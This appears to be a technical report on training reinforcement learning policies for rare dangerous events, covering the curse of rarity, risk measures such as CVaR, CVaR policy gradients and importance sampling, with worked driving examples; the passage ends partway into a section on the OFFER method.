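# Training reinforcement learning policies on rare dangerous situations by seeking out high-risk trajectories

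## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning neglect rare dangers?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, improves by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. This works well for situations that come up often, but dangerous situations are usually rare, so an agent that trains on events at their natural frequency gets almost no practice at the ones that could kill someone. The problem is most familiar from self-driving cars, where rare shifts in conditions and unusual events remain a major source of abrupt failure, according to *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Many methods try to solve it by making dangerous situations frequent during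 training.

### Policies, trajectories and the policy gradient

A small driving game in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem. The agent's car has to follow a leading car as closely as possible for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader picks an action at random: drive straight, accelerate, slow down, change lane or, with probability 0.002, brake hard. Every half second, the agent receives its position and speed relative to the leader and chooses to steer, accelerate, slow down or carry on. The information is delayed by 0.7 seconds to simulate human reaction time.

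The state is the information available to the agent at a given moment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete 30-second run with all its states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of those rewards, possibly with later ones discounted. The context is the features of the environment that vary between episodes and that a simulator can set, including the leader's sequence of 20 actions. The natural distribution is how often contexts and events occur where the policy will eventually operate.

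Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize expected return, which is the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. Policy gradient methods, a common approach, run a batch of episodes with the current policy. For each action taken, they compute the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that action more probable in that state, and multiply it by the episode's return. They then average over the batch and take a small step in the resulting direction. A trajectory τ with return R(τ) contributes R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s and the sum runs over the time steps. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from R(τ), so that actions from better-than-average episodes become more probable and actions from worse ones less probable.

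This estimate is correct on average over very many batches, but it can be far off in a single batch, and the problem with rare dangers begins with this error.

### What a batch contains

Greenberg and colleagues trained on batches of 400 episodes. Their leader makes 20 choices per episode, so it brakes hard at least once in about 3.9% of episodes, or roughly 16 per batch, which is plenty. If a hazard instead occurred in 1 episode in 1,000, the chance that a batch contained no such episode would be 0.999^400, or about 67%. About two out of three updates would then carry no information about the hazard.

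Those updates also pull the policy towards a smaller gap, because a car that follows more closely earns more in episodes where the leader never brakes hard. The remaining third of the batches has to undo this. Over a run of 500 updates (the number in the driving game), the agent would still meet the hazard about 200 times, which may be enough. If a hazard occurs only once in a million episodes, about 82% of training runs would finish without a single example.

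### Why a larger penalty does not cure it

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed why it is difficult to compensate for the rarity of accidents by penalizing each one heavily.

Their example is a car learning to overtake. A trajectory without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes, and a trajectory with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by p·r. When p·r is small compared with 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can have a higher expected return than a careful one, and training may well settle on it. To rule this out, r has to be much larger than 1/p. For a target of one accident in a billion trajectories, r must be far above a billion.

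A large enough penalty for accidents corrects the objective, but it also makes the expected return harder to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that when an accident has probability p and penalty r, the variance of the return grows roughly as p·r², which is larger than r when r is much larger than 1/p. They concluded that even estimating the expected return becomes difficult, let alone its gradient.

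If p = 1/1,000 and r = 10,000, ten times the threshold, accidents lower the expected return by 10, but no batch of 400 gives an average close to the true expected return. About 67% of batches contain no accident, and their average return is between −1 and 1. Another 27% contain exactly one, which lowers the average to about −25. The remaining 6% contain two or more and average about −50 or lower.

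Raising the accident penalty r further does not help either. If accidents occur with probability p per episode, their effect on the average return is p·r, and the typical error of that average over n episodes is about r·√(p/n). A larger penalty increases both in proportion, so the ratio of effect to error is √(n·p), which depends only on the expected number of accidents in a batch, n·p. Reducing the error to a tenth of the effect takes about 100 accidents per batch, which means 100,000 episodes at p = 1/1,000 and 100 billion at one in a billion.

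Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that baselines do not solve the problem, because a baseline has to be estimated from the same data and has the same instability. They also point out that an agent needs on average at least 1/p episodes to see one accident, whatever the algorithm. Their solution was to handle safety without learning. The learned part of their system chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane and whether to give way to a particular car. A conventional planner then finds a path that fits these desires as well as possible under hard constraints, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other vehicles.

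This is a serious alternative, but its guarantee is only as good as the predictions and assumptions inside the planner. Those are hard to check against rare events for much the same reason that a policy is hard to train on them. The published demonstration, a merging manoeuvre, relied on proprietary software, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not present it as a reproducible experiment. The bound of 1/p episodes also applies only when episodes are drawn at their natural frequency. A simulator can draw them at a different frequency, which matters for the rest of this report.

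### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) named the problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They focus instead on the noise that uneventful driving adds.

Training data can be divided into ordinary samples and critical ones, with the critical samples making up a small share ρ of the total. Suppose the ordinary samples' contributions to the gradient average out to zero, although the individual contributions are not zero. The gradient can then be estimated in two ways. The usual estimate averages the contributions of all samples. The other sets every ordinary contribution to zero but still divides by the total number of samples. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the usual estimate is larger by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger.

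The published version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, defined as the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability. Each additional unit of rarity means a tenfold drop in probability and a tenfold rise in the variance factor, so the factor is inversely proportional to the probability.

The result rests on two assumptions, which Liu and Feng state but do not consider strictly necessary in practice. One is that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average. This is plausible for their task, training simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car, but less plausible for training the car itself. In the car-following game, uneventful episodes have a systematic effect because they reward a smaller gap, and a learner that discarded them would have no incentive to follow closely.

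The other assumption is that the squared size of a sample's gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. It fails once accidents carry an enormous penalty, because their gradients are then much larger than the rest. The noise therefore has different sources in the two arguments. With a moderate penalty, uneventful driving obscures the few informative samples, whereas with the penalty needed for Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument, the few accidents change the estimate drastically whenever they are sampled. Raising or lowering the penalty trades one kind of noise for the other.

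Filtering out ordinary samples removes the noise they add, which can be a very large gain, but it is not enough because it does not produce any more dangerous samples. If 1 sample in 1,000 is critical, 67% of batches of 400 contain none, so an estimate that uses only critical samples is exactly zero for those batches.

Liu and Feng explained in the 2022 version that crashes alone are not enough to make up the critical samples. The gradient has to reflect rewards as well as penalties, so the critical set must also include near misses, in which the car met danger and escaped it. A batch of only crashes provides little information about which actions would have avoided them. Even within a crash trajectory, the part before anything went wrong may hold no useful information. Later methods that train only on critical moments build on this observation.

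Near misses are also useful because they are much more common than crashes. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), an account of follow-up work by Liu's group, reports that they occur a thousand times more often in simulated testing. It also reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's Mcity test facility. This is the university's own announcement and does not define the measure behind the percentage, so the figure is better evidence that near misses help than of the size of the benefit.

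### Why success makes it worse

As a policy learns to avoid accidents, it has fewer accidents to learn from. Liu and Feng point out that as self-driving cars in general get safer, safety-critical events become rarer, which makes the next improvement harder. The table applies the same batch arithmetic to a policy that gets steadily safer.

| Share of episodes that end in failure | Failures expected in 400 episodes | Batches with no failure |
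|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |

Early in training, the agent fails often and learns quickly. Somewhere between the second and third rows, failures become too rare to teach it much. The method doesn't detect this point, and the average return may look excellent. After it, there are few failures to counteract the updates from uneventful episodes, so the policy can drift back towards the behaviour that caused the failures until they become common enough to correct it again.

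The numbers for real roads are far beyond the last row of the table. Liu and Feng estimate that human drivers average about 100 million miles between fatal events. Some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than that, which implies a fatality rate of around one per 10 billion miles. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) estimates that test vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to encounter accidents and near misses repeatedly. Developers therefore cannot collect enough failures to train on by driving test vehicles on real roads.

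This problem is slightly less severe because hazards don't have to become rarer as the policy improves, even though failures do. In the driving game, the leader brakes hard just as often whether or not the car behind it is driven skillfully. A simulator that controls the leader can therefore keep making it brake hard long after the collisions have stopped.

### Changing the sampling and changing the goal

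The common remedy is to make dangerous situations more frequent in training. The sampler, which chooses the agent's contexts or starting states, can draw hazardous ones far more often than they occur naturally. If it puts a 1-in-1,000 hazard into half of all episodes, a batch of 400 contains about 200 examples on average instead of 0.4. The result depends on whether the designer corrects for this oversampling.

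With correction, the training program multiplies each episode's contribution to the gradient by an importance weight, which is the episode's natural probability divided by its probability under the sampler. Hazardous episodes here get a weight of 0.002 and ordinary ones a weight of 1.998. On average, the weighted batch gives the same gradient as natural sampling. The goal is still to maximize ordinary expected return, but the batch provides much better information about the part that depends on the hazard.

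Without correction, the agent maximises its average return in a world where the hazard occurs half the time, which is a more cautious goal than maximising it at the natural frequency. Suppose that following closely earns 1 extra point per episode but loses 500 points whenever the hazard occurs. If the hazard naturally occurs in one episode in 1,000, the expected loss is half a point, so following closely comes out half a point ahead. If it occurs in half of all episodes, the expected loss is 250 points, so keeping a distance is better. A corrected learner would follow closely whichever frequency it trained on, because that maximises its average return at the natural frequency.

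A policy can behave dangerously because it had too little experience of the danger in training, or because the risky behavior has the highest expected return despite the danger. Better sampling fixes only the first problem. *Replay For Safety* (2021) demonstrates the second with Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected return of each action in each state. In an environment with a cliff, falling off gave a reward of −12 and reaching the goal gave +10. Ordinary Q-learning arrived at the policy with the highest expected return, which was also the most dangerous one. Changing which past experiences the learner replayed during training made the objective more cautious and produced a safer policy with a slightly lower expected return.

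Designers can also build caution explicitly into the objective. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst few per cent of trajectories. The choice of objective is separate from the choice of sampler, so a sampler that favours dangerous trajectories can be used with either a cautious or a risk-neutral objective.

The term "risk-seeking" is confusing because it can describe either a policy or a sampler. A risk-seeking policy gives extra weight to good outcomes and accepts a greater risk of bad ones to get them, which is undesirable in a car. A risk-seeking sampler picks dangerous training conditions, such as icy roads and erratic drivers, so that the policy learns to cope with them. In most methods called risk-seeking, the term refers to the sampler. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler also deliberately draws the worst conditions, but they describe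 it as preserving risk aversion because that is its effect on the policy.

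## What should a policy maximise when rare disasters matter?

To compare two policies, a training program has to reduce each policy's range of returns to a single score. The choice of score determines how much a rare disaster counts. In an imaginary driving example, a fast policy has a return of 10 in 99% of trajectories and crashes in the other 1%, for a return of −100. A slow policy always has a return of 8.

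### Five ways to score a policy

**Expected return**, E[R] for a return R, is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 for the fast policy and 8 for the slow one, so maximising it favours the fast policy. It weights a disaster in proportion to its probability, however severe the disaster is.

**Mean-variance** scores subtract a penalty for spread from the mean, giving E[R] − (λ/2) · Var[R], where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is about 119.8 for the fast policy and zero for the slow one. The slow policy scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.015.

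Variance, however, penalises unusually good returns as well as unusually bad ones. A third, lucky policy might return 8 in 99% of trajectories and 118 in the rest. It scores 7.9 at λ = 0.02, so a mean-variance designer would prefer the slow policy, even though the lucky one never does worse. Variance also doesn't distinguish a rare large loss from frequent small ones. A policy that returns either 19.8 or −2.0 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as the fast policy, but it never crashes. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) notes that mean-variance is known to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

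**Entropic risk** replaces the variance with an exponential and scores a policy by −(1/λ) · ln E[exp(−λR)]. The term exp(−λR) grows quickly as the return falls, so large losses dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back to units of return. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, interpret the score as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that is worth as much as the gamble. For small λ it is approximately the mean-variance score, but it also reflects the asymmetry of the returns. At λ = 0.02 the lucky policy scores 8.4 and the fast one 6.1.

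The parameter λ is hard to choose. The fast policy is worth about 8.0 at λ = 0.01 and −14.7 at λ = 0.05, and a designer could not predict that drop from the values of λ alone. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that the score does not scale with the rewards. If a designer divided every reward by 10 and kept λ at 0.02, the fast policy would again score highest.

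**Value at risk** (VaR) is a quantile, the largest number x for which the probability of a return below x is at most α. At α = 5% the fast policy scores 10, because its return falls below 10 in only 1% of trajectories. It would still score 10 if the crash lost a million points. At α = 0.5% the score drops to −100.

This makes VaR a poor objective for rare disasters, but it can be a natural constraint. Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that requiring the probability of a trajectory's total cost exceeding some limit to be at most ε is the same as limiting VaR. Regulators and engineers often state safety requirements as probability limits of this kind.

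**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) averages over the whole lower tail, so the depth of the losses matters as well as their frequency. Many papers write it as E[R | R ≤ q], where q is the α-quantile of the return. That formula is correct only when returns are continuous. The fast policy's 5% quantile is 10 and all its returns are at or below 10, so the formula would give 8.9, the ordinary mean. Two other definitions work in every case:

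- CVaR = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_β dβ, the average of all the quantiles β below α.
- CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[max(y − R, 0)] }, where the best y is the α-quantile.

With the first, the worst 5% of the fast policy's trajectories are the 1% that crash and another 4% that return 10. Their average return is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12. The second gives the same answer with y = 10, since 10 − 20 × 0.01 × 110 = −12.

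| Score | Fast policy | Slow policy | Lucky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8.9 | 8 | 9.1 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.02 | 7.7 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.02 | 6.1 | 8 | 8.4 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | −12 | 8 | 8 |

The slow and lucky policies tie in the last row because returns above the quantile don't affect CVaR. Tamar and colleagues mention a common compromise of maximising expected return among the policies whose CVaR stays above some minimum. With a minimum of zero, that rule would exclude the fast policy and select the lucky one.

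### CVaR as training in a more dangerous world

CVaR has a second interpretation, which connects it to deliberately sampling dangerous situations. It is the lowest average return that someone could produce by changing the probabilities of a policy's outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α.

At α = 5% the limit is a factor of 20, so the probability of the crash rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the probability of the good outcome falls from 0.99 to 0.8, and the average becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. Maximising CVaR therefore amounts to training for a world where disasters are more common than they really are.

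This representation was already standard for single random outcomes. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended it to decisions made over time. In their version, the environment's transition probabilities can change at each step, but the factors by which they change along any one trajectory must multiply to no more than 1/α. If α is 0.05 and one unlucky event has already become 20 times as likely, the next one cannot be made more likely too. They concluded that a policy with a high CVaR is also robust to errors in the model of the environment, up to the same limit.

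The fast policy's expected return is 10 − 110p when it crashes with probability p, so it falls below the slow policy's return of 8 once p exceeds about 1.8%. If the model's estimate of 1% is too low by a factor of two, the slow policy is better even for someone who cares only about the average. At α = 5%, CVaR protects against errors up to a factor of 20.

CVaR gives no protection against dangers that the model leaves out. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that the changes to probabilities are multiplicative, so an event with probability zero keeps probability zero. For example, training in a simulator that never produces black ice will not prepare a policy for it at any risk level.

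Making a hazard more frequent in a simulator, without correcting for it afterwards, has a similar effect to maximising CVaR, but the hazard stays at the frequency the designer picked. CVaR instead gives extra weight to whichever outcomes are worst for the current policy, and these change during training. Once a car has learned to handle hard braking, its worst 5% of trajectories may come from careless lane changes. A simulator that still makes the leader brake 20 times too often would then keep emphasising braking when lane changes need more training.

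### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar and colleagues showed how to maximise CVaR with a policy gradient. Let p(τ) be the probability density of trajectory τ under the current policy and q the α-quantile of its return. For continuous returns,

CVaR = (1/α) · ∫ p(τ) R(τ) dτ, taken over trajectories with R(τ) ≤ q.

A small change in the policy's parameters affects this integral in two ways. It makes some trajectories in the tail more or less probable, and it moves the boundary q. Differentiating gives one term for each, with f(q) as the density of returns at the boundary and both integrals again over the tail:

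∇CVaR = (1/α) · [ ∫ ∇p(τ) R(τ) dτ + q · f(q) · ∇q ].

The second term is awkward because it would require estimates of f(q) and ∇q. However, the tail always contains a fraction α of the probability, by definition. That total cannot change, so its derivative is zero:

∫ ∇p(τ) dτ + f(q) · ∇q = 0.

This means that f(q) · ∇q can be replaced by −∫ ∇p(τ) dτ, which leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) · ∫ ∇p(τ) (R(τ) − q) dτ.

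The last step is the one behind the ordinary policy gradient. The gradient ∇p(τ) equals p(τ) · ∇ log p(τ), and the environment's own probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so ∇ log p(τ) is just the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the time steps. The result is an average over the tail:

∇CVaR = E[ (R(τ) − q) · Σ ∇ log π(a|s) | R(τ) ≤ q ].

To estimate it, the training program runs N trajectories and keeps the αN with the lowest returns. It uses the highest of those returns as its estimate of q, then averages the expression in the brackets over the trajectories it kept.

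An ordinary policy gradient can subtract any constant baseline from the return, since the choice changes only the noise. Here the baseline has to be q, to account for the movement of the boundary. Tamar and colleagues showed that running an ordinary policy gradient on the worst 5% of trajectories without subtracting q gives the wrong gradient however many samples there are, with an error that can be arbitrarily large. Their own estimate is also biased, because the quantile comes from the same batch, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

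With α = 5% and a batch of 400, the method learns from only the 20 worst trajectories and discards the other 380. Greenberg and colleagues describe this as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with ordinary policy gradients. The problem is worse when returns are discrete. A batch from the fast policy contains about four crashes, so the 20 worst trajectories are typically those four and 16 that returned 10. The estimate of q is then 10, so R(τ) − q is zero for the 16 and only the four crashes contribute to the update. About 1.8% of batches contain no crashes, and the gradient is then exactly zero.

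The difference R(τ) − q is never positive for trajectories in the tail, so each of them can only make its own actions less probable. Good trajectories do not directly make their actions more probable, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

For very rare disasters, α has to be small too. If the fast policy crashed once in a million trajectories, its CVaR at 5% would be 9.998, and the policy would easily beat the slow one. The slow policy would win only for α below about 0.0055%, and at that level a batch of 400 contains an average of 0.02 trajectories from the tail. Tangri and Calliess likewise find that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted probability of failure is small. Tamar and colleagues oversampled bad trajectories, so that more of the batch falls in the tail, and corrected with importance weights.

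### Risk over the whole trajectory or at every step

So far, CVaR has applied to the return of a whole trajectory, which is called static risk. Dynamic risk, also called nested or iterated risk, applies the risk measure at every step. The value of a state is then the CVaR of the sum of the next reward and the next state's value.

The two can give very different answers. For example, at each of 10 junctions on a trip, a driver might either cross at once, with a 10% chance of losing 10 points, or wait and lose 5 points for certain. Waiting every time loses 50 points, while crossing at once every time loses 10 on average.

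With α = 10%, static CVaR is the average result over the worst tenth of trips. A driver who always crosses immediately loses about 28.5 points on average in those trips, which is better than the 50 points lost by waiting. Dynamic CVaR instead takes the worst tenth of outcomes at each junction separately, and each time that outcome is a loss of 10. These losses add up to a score of −100 for crossing immediately, so waiting scores better, even though the probability of actually losing 100 points is one in 10 billion.

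Chow and colleagues' limit on the product of the factors explains the gap. Raising the probability of one loss from 10% to 100% uses up the entire factor of 10. Static CVaR allows only one such factor for the whole trip, whereas dynamic CVaR allows a new one at every junction. This is why Chow and colleagues consider dynamic risk very conservative.

Dynamic risk is still popular because it is much easier to compute. Marthe and colleagues object that it doesn't optimise the measure the designer chose and usually approximates it poorly. It can also give different scores to two policies with the same distribution of total returns, which makes the score hard to interpret. Static risk is the appropriate measure for a requirement about whole trips, such as the damage done in the worst 1% of them.

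A third approach is to learn the distribution of future returns for each action and always pick the action with the highest CVaR from that point on. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that several methods work this way. They cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik (2022) in which this rule finds neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one.

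### Why static CVaR is hard to solve

Much of reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a trajectory, calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for expected return because an average of averages is the overall average. CVaR does not have this property, and the best action in a state can depend on what happened earlier.

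Suppose that a trip begins with a 5% chance of a breakdown that costs 200 points, after which the driver chooses between the fast and slow policies. Let α be 10%. Every trip with a breakdown is among the worst 10% whatever the driver does next, so only the average matters on those trips, and fast driving is better because it averages 8.9 points rather than 8. On the other trips, a crash would be among the worst 10%, so slow driving is better. The best plan is therefore to drive fast after a breakdown and slowly otherwise, which gives a CVaR of −91.55, compared with −92 for always driving slowly and −101 for always driving fast.

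The plan is also unstable, because a driver who recalculated the 10% CVaR for the rest of the trip after a breakdown would get −1 for fast driving and 8 for slow, and would abandon the plan. This problem, called time inconsistency, is a reason to doubt that static CVaR always matches what people mean by caution, since few passengers would want a car to take more risks because the trip had already gone badly. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives an example with a larger gap, where a policy that remembers an earlier state reaches a CVaR of 0.75 and no policy without that memory exceeds 0.5.

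One correct solution, based on the second definition of CVaR above, is to add the reward collected so far to the state. For a fixed threshold y, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below y, which is an ordinary expected-return problem once the agent knows its running total. An outer search then finds the best y. However, the running total is continuous and has no natural bounds, so the table of values can become enormous. Luo and Delage (2026) add in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the reward arrives only at the end of the trajectory, which gives the agent little guidance along the way.

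In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state instead. The risk level lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid of values would cover it, and the method was meant to find the best policy for every risk level at once. Many later algorithms built on this method. In 2023, Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is.

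Their counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and α is 50%. In the first state, it can take 0 for certain or gamble, with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, it receives 10. Gambling gives a CVaR of −14 and playing safe gives 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the dynamic program calculates 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. The agent commits to an action, and CVaR is then calculated using the worst reweighting for that action. The dynamic program reverses this order and chooses the best action separately for each possible reweighting. It chooses the gamble when the first state gets a lot of weight and the safe action when that state gets less. No real policy can do both, so the calculated value is too high. The method works for evaluating a fixed policy, which may be why the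 mistake went unnoticed for so long. Godbout and Durand later found an environment in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels. They recommend training a separate policy for the risk level that matters.

Among the usual risk measures, only entropic risk has a recursion like the one for expected return. Marthe and colleagues use this recursion to approximate the others. They compute the finite set of policies that are optimal for entropic risk across all values of λ, then select one using a bound on VaR or CVaR. For large problems, many researchers instead use the CVaR policy gradient with a policy that depends only on the current state. This policy may do worse than the best history-dependent one, but training it does not rely on a faulty recursion.

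### When pricing the disaster is enough

Designers don't always need a risk measure. If they can express the harm of a crash in the same units as the other rewards, expected return may already favour the right policy. The fast policy wins in the example because a crash has a return of only −100. If that return were −190, the two policies would tie, and at −1,000 the fast policy's average would be −0.1. Anyone who finds the fast policy unacceptable at −100 may simply think the penalty for a crash is too small.

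Expected return is most convincing as an objective when the same policy runs many times and its gains and losses add up. Over a million trips, the fast policy would collect about 8.9 million points, with a standard deviation of only about 11,000, while the slow one would collect 8 million. If −100 really accounts for all the harm of a crash, using the slow policy for all these trips gives up about 900,000 points and removes very little uncertainty about the total.

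A designer who switches to CVaR still has to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be. If a crash returns −190 instead of −100, the fast policy's CVaR at 5% falls from −12 to −30. VaR is less sensitive to the penalty, but only because it ignores how severe outcomes beyond the quantile are.

Adding a penalty for disasters to the reward is not always enough. The harm may depend on the total losses, as when a series of them bankrupts a company, so no fixed penalty per event can represent it. If the probability of a disaster is uncertain, protection against model error is worth some loss of expected reward. People may also be unable to agree on the size of the penalty. Tangri and Calliess argue that finding a suitable penalty can take too much trial and error, and that one fixed in advance may produce an unsafe policy or make learning intractable. They prefer a hard limit on the probability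 of failure.

The correct penalty for a crash defines what the policy should maximise, but an agent that almost never crashes in training still cannot estimate the penalty's effect, for the reasons Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave.

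## How can rare events be sampled more often without changing the goal?

The importance weights that correct for oversampling come from a statistical technique called importance sampling. People who simulate queues, call centres and communication systems use it to estimate the probability of rare failures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applied it to agents that learn in a simulator.

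### Why the weighted average is correct

Let p(x) be the natural probability of an episode x, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, the altered distribution from which the simulator draws. Let f(x) be the quantity to average, such as the return or the episode's contribution to the policy gradient. With the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), the average over the simulator's episodes is

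E_q[w(x) · f(x)] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)

= Σ p(x) · f(x) = E_p[f(x)].

The q(x) terms cancel, so the choice of proposal affects only the noise in the estimate, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) · f(x) is not zero.

For example, suppose an event has probability 0.001 and carries a penalty of 1,000, so the average penalty is 1 point per episode. With natural sampling, the variance of the penalty is 0.001 × 1,000² − 1² = 999. If the simulator raises the event's probability to 0.2, each episode with the event gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 and contributes a weighted penalty of 5. The average is still 0.2 × 5 = 1, but the variance is now 0.2 × 5² − 1² = 4. In a batch of 400 episodes, the typical error in the estimated average falls from about 1.6, which is larger than the average penalty itself, to 0.1. Natural sampling would need about 100,000 episodes to reach the same accuracy.

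If the simulator produces the event with probability q, the variance of the weighted penalty is 1/q − 1, which falls to zero at q = 1. But at q = 1 the simulator never produces an ordinary episode, so the weighted average is 0.001 × (−1,000) = −1 regardless of how the policy performs in the other 99.9% of cases. The proof fails here because ordinary episodes have a positive p(x) but a q(x) of zero.

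A value just below 1 makes the estimate correct again but extremely noisy, because the few ordinary episodes get very large weights. The table uses a return of 1 for an ordinary episode and −1,000 for an episode with the event.

| Event probability in the simulator | Weight with the event | Weight without it | Variance of the weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (natural) | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
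| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 1.25 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | 9.99 | 11.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 | 999 |

The best probability for sampling the event is close to 0.5 because the two kinds of episode contribute almost equally to the average. Episodes with the event contribute 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the rest contribute 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. If the penalty were larger, the best probability would be higher.

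The same correction works when the goal is risk-averse. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player to maximise CVaR and found that the correction significantly improved their results.

### Learning values when the event is known

Frank and colleagues considered events that the environment causes regardless of what the agent does, such as a link failing in a computer network or a gust of wind rolling a robot over. At each step, the event happens with a small probability ε, and the next state then comes from a distribution g. Otherwise it comes from a distribution f, which depends on the agent's action a:

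p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) · f(s′|s, a) + ε · g(s′|s).

The designer has to know ε and be able to set a different value, ε̂, in the simulator. A step with the event gets a weight of ε/ε̂, and a step without it gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). The designer doesn't have to know f or g, because the simulator leaves them unchanged and they cancel in the weight. An earlier method, the adaptive sampling algorithm (ASA) of Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, required the designer to know and control every transition probability.

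The algorithm estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy, meaning the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow. It builds on temporal-difference learning, which after each step moves the old state's estimate a little towards a target: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. Frank and colleagues multiply this target by the importance weight.

Their algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it learns. It keeps a running estimate T of how much the event contributes to a state's value and another, U, of how much everything else contributes, then sets

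ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|).

In the example above, T = −1 and U = 0.999, so the rule gives 0.5, the best value in the table. A floor and a ceiling keep ε̂ away from 0 and 1, so both kinds of step still occur.

Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values when the program stores a separate value for each state, and to the same estimates as ordinary TD learning when it uses a linear function of the state's features. Both results are about evaluating a fixed policy, not improving one.

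The first tests of the algorithm used random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare state had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000, so the rare event in these tests was beneficial. Ordinary TD learning got 2,300 steps for every step of the new algorithm, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event. The new algorithm still had smaller errors, and it did nearly as well as ASA with much less information.

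The second test was a simulated telecommunications network between ten North American cities. The policy connected them with nine links, so a single failure cut the network in two and led to large penalties for undelivered traffic. Each link naturally failed about once in 1,460 days, but the algorithm settled on a rate of about once in 54 days. With this oversampling, its value estimate converged quickly, whereas ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and reached the same value only on longer runs. Faster learning matters in this task because every episode simulates ten years of traffic, with a routing calculation for each day.

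The learned probability that some link would fail on a given day was 0.155. Frank and colleagues give the natural probability as 0.00896, although nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days would give about 0.006. Such discrepancies matter because the correction uses the natural probability. If the designer sets ε to half its true value, the estimate includes only half the loss from the event.

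The assumption that the event does not depend on the agent's actions is also restrictive, because it covers a leading car's hard braking but not the agent's own crashes.

Temporal difference (TD) learning can also reduce the number of episodes needed, without oversampling. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* compares a least-squares form of TD learning with averaging the outcomes of sampled trajectories. In environments with a finite number of states, the TD method estimates very small quantities to a given relative accuracy far more efficiently.

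### Choosing the proposal automatically

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) addresses the case where the designer does not know which events matter. Its method, off-environment reinforcement learning, alternates between updating the policy with an importance-weighted policy gradient and updating the proposal's parameters ψ to make that gradient less noisy.

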